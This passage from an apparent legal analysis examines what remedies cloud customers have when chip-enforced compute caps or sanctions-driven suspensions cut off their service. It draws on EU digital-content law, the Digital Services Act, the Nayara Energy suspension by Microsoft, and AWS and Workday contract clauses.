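The maker of an accelerator whose rules expire couldn't use Sony's best defence, that the owner still had a working product. If the owner in the running example declined the 1,000-chip cap, its 10,000 chips would lock down on day 90. The owner's claim would also depend on what the seller had promised. A manufacturer that advertised a chip's full performance and didn't mention later limits might have to repay part of the price. One that told buyers from the start that outside authorities could change the rules would be fairly safe, and it's hard to see how anyone could buy a flexHEG chip without knowing this.

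### A right to leave, for consumers only

EU law now deals with such changes more directly. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers digital content and services that a trader supplies over a period of time, such as cloud storage. The trader has to keep the service up to the standard in the contract. It may make further changes only under these conditions:

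1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The trader informs the consumer clearly.
4. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use, the trader explains it reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep. The explanation must cover what will change, when, and the right to leave.

The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the change, whichever is later. The consumer loses this right if the trader lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. Sony's 2010 offer would probably have failed this condition, because owners who kept the old firmware lost the online service. The console's firmware would generally fall under a companion directive on the sale of goods, which covers software that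 a device needs in order to work.

Suppose this rule protected the cloud customer in the running example, and the customer learned on day 60 that the cap would apply from day 90. The customer could leave without penalty until day 120, when its training run should have ended. Leaving would save some rent but wouldn't finish the run, and other providers' chips might have the same cap.

However, the rule doesn't protect this customer. The European Union defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession, which excludes any company that owns or rents accelerators for its work. Member states may extend the protection to start-ups and other small businesses, though a company with 10,000 accelerators would hardly count as small. The usual justification for the limit is that businesses can read their contracts and bargain over them. That is reasonable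 for a company that buys chips by the thousand, but much less so for a hospital that rents 100 on standard terms.

### Nayara Energy and the EU sanctions

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. S&P Global puts Nayara's share of India's refining capacity at about 8 per cent. On 18 July 2025 the EU included the company in a new package of sanctions against Russia. According to WorldECR, the main reason was that the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara.

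Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara on 28 July, ten days after the sanctions, according to Rediff (2025). Staff lost Outlook email and Teams, and Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025) reports that Microsoft gave no prior notice. In a statement carried in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it also could not reach its own data, despite "fully paid-up licences". It turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company that also publishes news, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

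Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract. Nayara used Section 9 of India's arbitration statute, according to *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025). Section 9 lets a court protect one side of a dispute while the main case goes to arbitration. On 28 July the court formally notified Microsoft of the petition. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing that day.

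By Thyagarajan's account of the hearing, Nayara no longer pressed for an urgent order once its services were back, and the judge let it withdraw the petition and return to court if the trouble recurred. The judge did not decide whether Microsoft had broken the contract, although Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour.

Nayara argued, with some force, that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension and that Microsoft had relied on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. EU sanctions generally bind EU companies and business done in the EU, and this contract was between an Indian refiner and the Indian arm of an American company. But Microsoft has European subsidiaries, so it had some reason for caution. Microsoft never publicly explained its reading of the sanctions. After restoring the services, it said only that it supported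 its customers and was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

It's unclear how much the lawsuit achieved. The timing suggests that the prospect of a court order helped, but Microsoft may have changed its mind about the sanctions, or worried about its reputation in a country where Nayara supplies much of the fuel. A small cloud customer could not count on the same response. The suspension was a fairly small part of Nayara's troubles. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the refinery's reduced output to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

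### Suspension and notice in cloud contracts

A contract can allow a provider to suspend a customer before hearing the customer's objections. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes the 14 August 2026 version of the customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice to you" if it reasonably determines that the customer, or anyone using the customer's service, is in material breach. The same archive attributes a gentler clause to Workday, a supplier of cloud business software, which promises "a reasonable warning or cure period" before it ends a contract for a breach, except where the breach justifies ending it at once.

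| What the provider does | Notice the customer can expect |
|---|---|
| AWS suspends service for a material breach | None before the suspension |
| AWS discontinues something to comply with the law | As much as is reasonably practicable |
| AWS weakens a promise about service levels | At least 90 days |
| Workday ends a contract for a breach | A reasonable warning or time to put things right, with exceptions |

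The two breach clauses are not exactly equivalent, because a provider can lift a suspension, while ending a contract is usually permanent. But an immediate suspension can still cause most of the harm that ending the contract would, as it did for Nayara.

Neither breach clause fits a customer that has done nothing wrong, such as the one whose training run is half finished when the cap arrives. AWS's clause on discontinued services fits better. AWS doesn't owe its normal notice if it has to discontinue something to "comply with law", but it promises as much notice as is "reasonably practicable under the circumstances". How much notice the customer gets therefore depends on how much the provider gets. If the data-centre owner had agreed to such a clause, learned of the cap on day 15 and told nobody until day 85, the customer would probably have a good claim.

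Even then, the owner could argue that the clause doesn't apply because it has not discontinued anything, since the customer can still rent 2,000 chips and run two separate jobs of 1,000. A service-level agreement may not help the customer either if the owner has promised only that the chips will be switched on and reachable.

### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects business customers as well as consumers. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, cloud computing counts as hosting, so cloud providers must describe in their terms any restrictions they place on the information that customers store or process. They must apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. They must also tell customers about significant changes to the terms, though the Act sets no minimum notice, and offer them a point of contact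 that does not rely solely on automated tools.

Article 17 also requires a hosting provider that suspends or ends a service, wholly or partly, to give the customer a "clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and how the customer can challenge the decision.

But the duty arises only if the provider acts because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. Microsoft seems to have suspended Nayara because the EU had sanctioned the company, not because of anything in its files. A customer in the EU that lost its service for the same reason would probably have no right to a statement under Article 17.

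A restriction enforced by the chip itself fits Article 17 even less well. The article expressly covers automated decisions, but a cap on linked chips limits the amount of computing regardless of what information the customer is processing. The cloud provider may also not have imposed the restriction, since the approvers wrote it and the chip applied it. Neither the approvers nor the manufacturer hosts the customer's data.

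The customer could reply that its training program is information it gave the provider, and that the provider's terms prohibit any program that exceeds the cap. This argument would be stronger if the provider itself acted, for example by closing the account.

| Event | Does the customer get a statement under Article 17? |
|---|---|
| The provider closes an account because it holds illegal files | Yes |
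| The provider suspends a customer for repeatedly submitting jobs above the cap, which its terms prohibit | Possibly |
| The chip refuses a 2,000-chip job under rules the approvers signed | Probably not |
| The provider cuts off a customer because it is under sanctions | Probably not |
| An authority orders the provider to act against specific illegal content | No, but a separate duty to inform the customer applies |

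Even a customer that received reasons would have few ways to contest them. The Act requires online platforms, such as social networks, to run a free complaints system and take part in out-of-court settlement. Cloud services that only supply the underlying storage and computing don't normally count as platforms, so their customers would have to rely on the contract or go to court.

### Claims against a provider that is only obeying a rule

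The customer's best claim may be that the provider did more than the rule required. Nayara made this kind of complaint about Microsoft's reading of the sanctions. Providers have a reason to be overcautious, because they could lose their supply of chips for breaking a rule but only one customer for applying it too broadly. An owner without a licence under BIS's November 2026 rule, for example, might cut off its only Chinese customer completely, even though the rule would still permit 757 H200s. The customer could then ask a court whether the contract allowed the owner to withdraw those chips.

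The customer could also ask for a refund. Between day 90 and day 120 it pays for 1,000 chips that can no longer join its run, or 30,000 chip-days. Commercial contracts often excuse a supplier that fails to deliver because of a change in the law, but that doesn't necessarily entitle the supplier to charge for a service it didn't deliver. The owner would answer that the chips were available for other work. Compensation for the delay itself would be harder to get, since the owner didn't cause it and many cloud contracts exclude lost profits.

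Access to saved work is a more modest request and could be worth more. By day 90 the half-finished run has used 60,000 chip-days of computing, and with a copy of the saved work the customer could continue elsewhere if it found a provider without the cap. A judge might well order the owner to hand over the customer's own files at short notice, since this would be little trouble for the owner. The authority would object if it was worried about the model and not just the size of the job, because a half-trained model may be what it wants to keep from spreading.

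The contract mostly determines whether the owner must pass on a warning promptly, apply for an exemption or appeal. A large cloud customer could insist on a clause requiring all three, but a small one that accepts standard terms can rarely do so. The PlayStation owners could sue Sony over its advertising because they had bought the consoles, but a cloud customer has no obvious claim against the chip's manufacturer because it never bought the chip.

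Nayara got its email back within two days because Microsoft controlled the service and could switch it on again. The owner of a chip that enforces the approvers' rules can't restore service that way, even if a court orders it. A judge in Kuala Lumpur could make the owner pay for the delay if the contract allowed it, but could not get the run finished by day 120.
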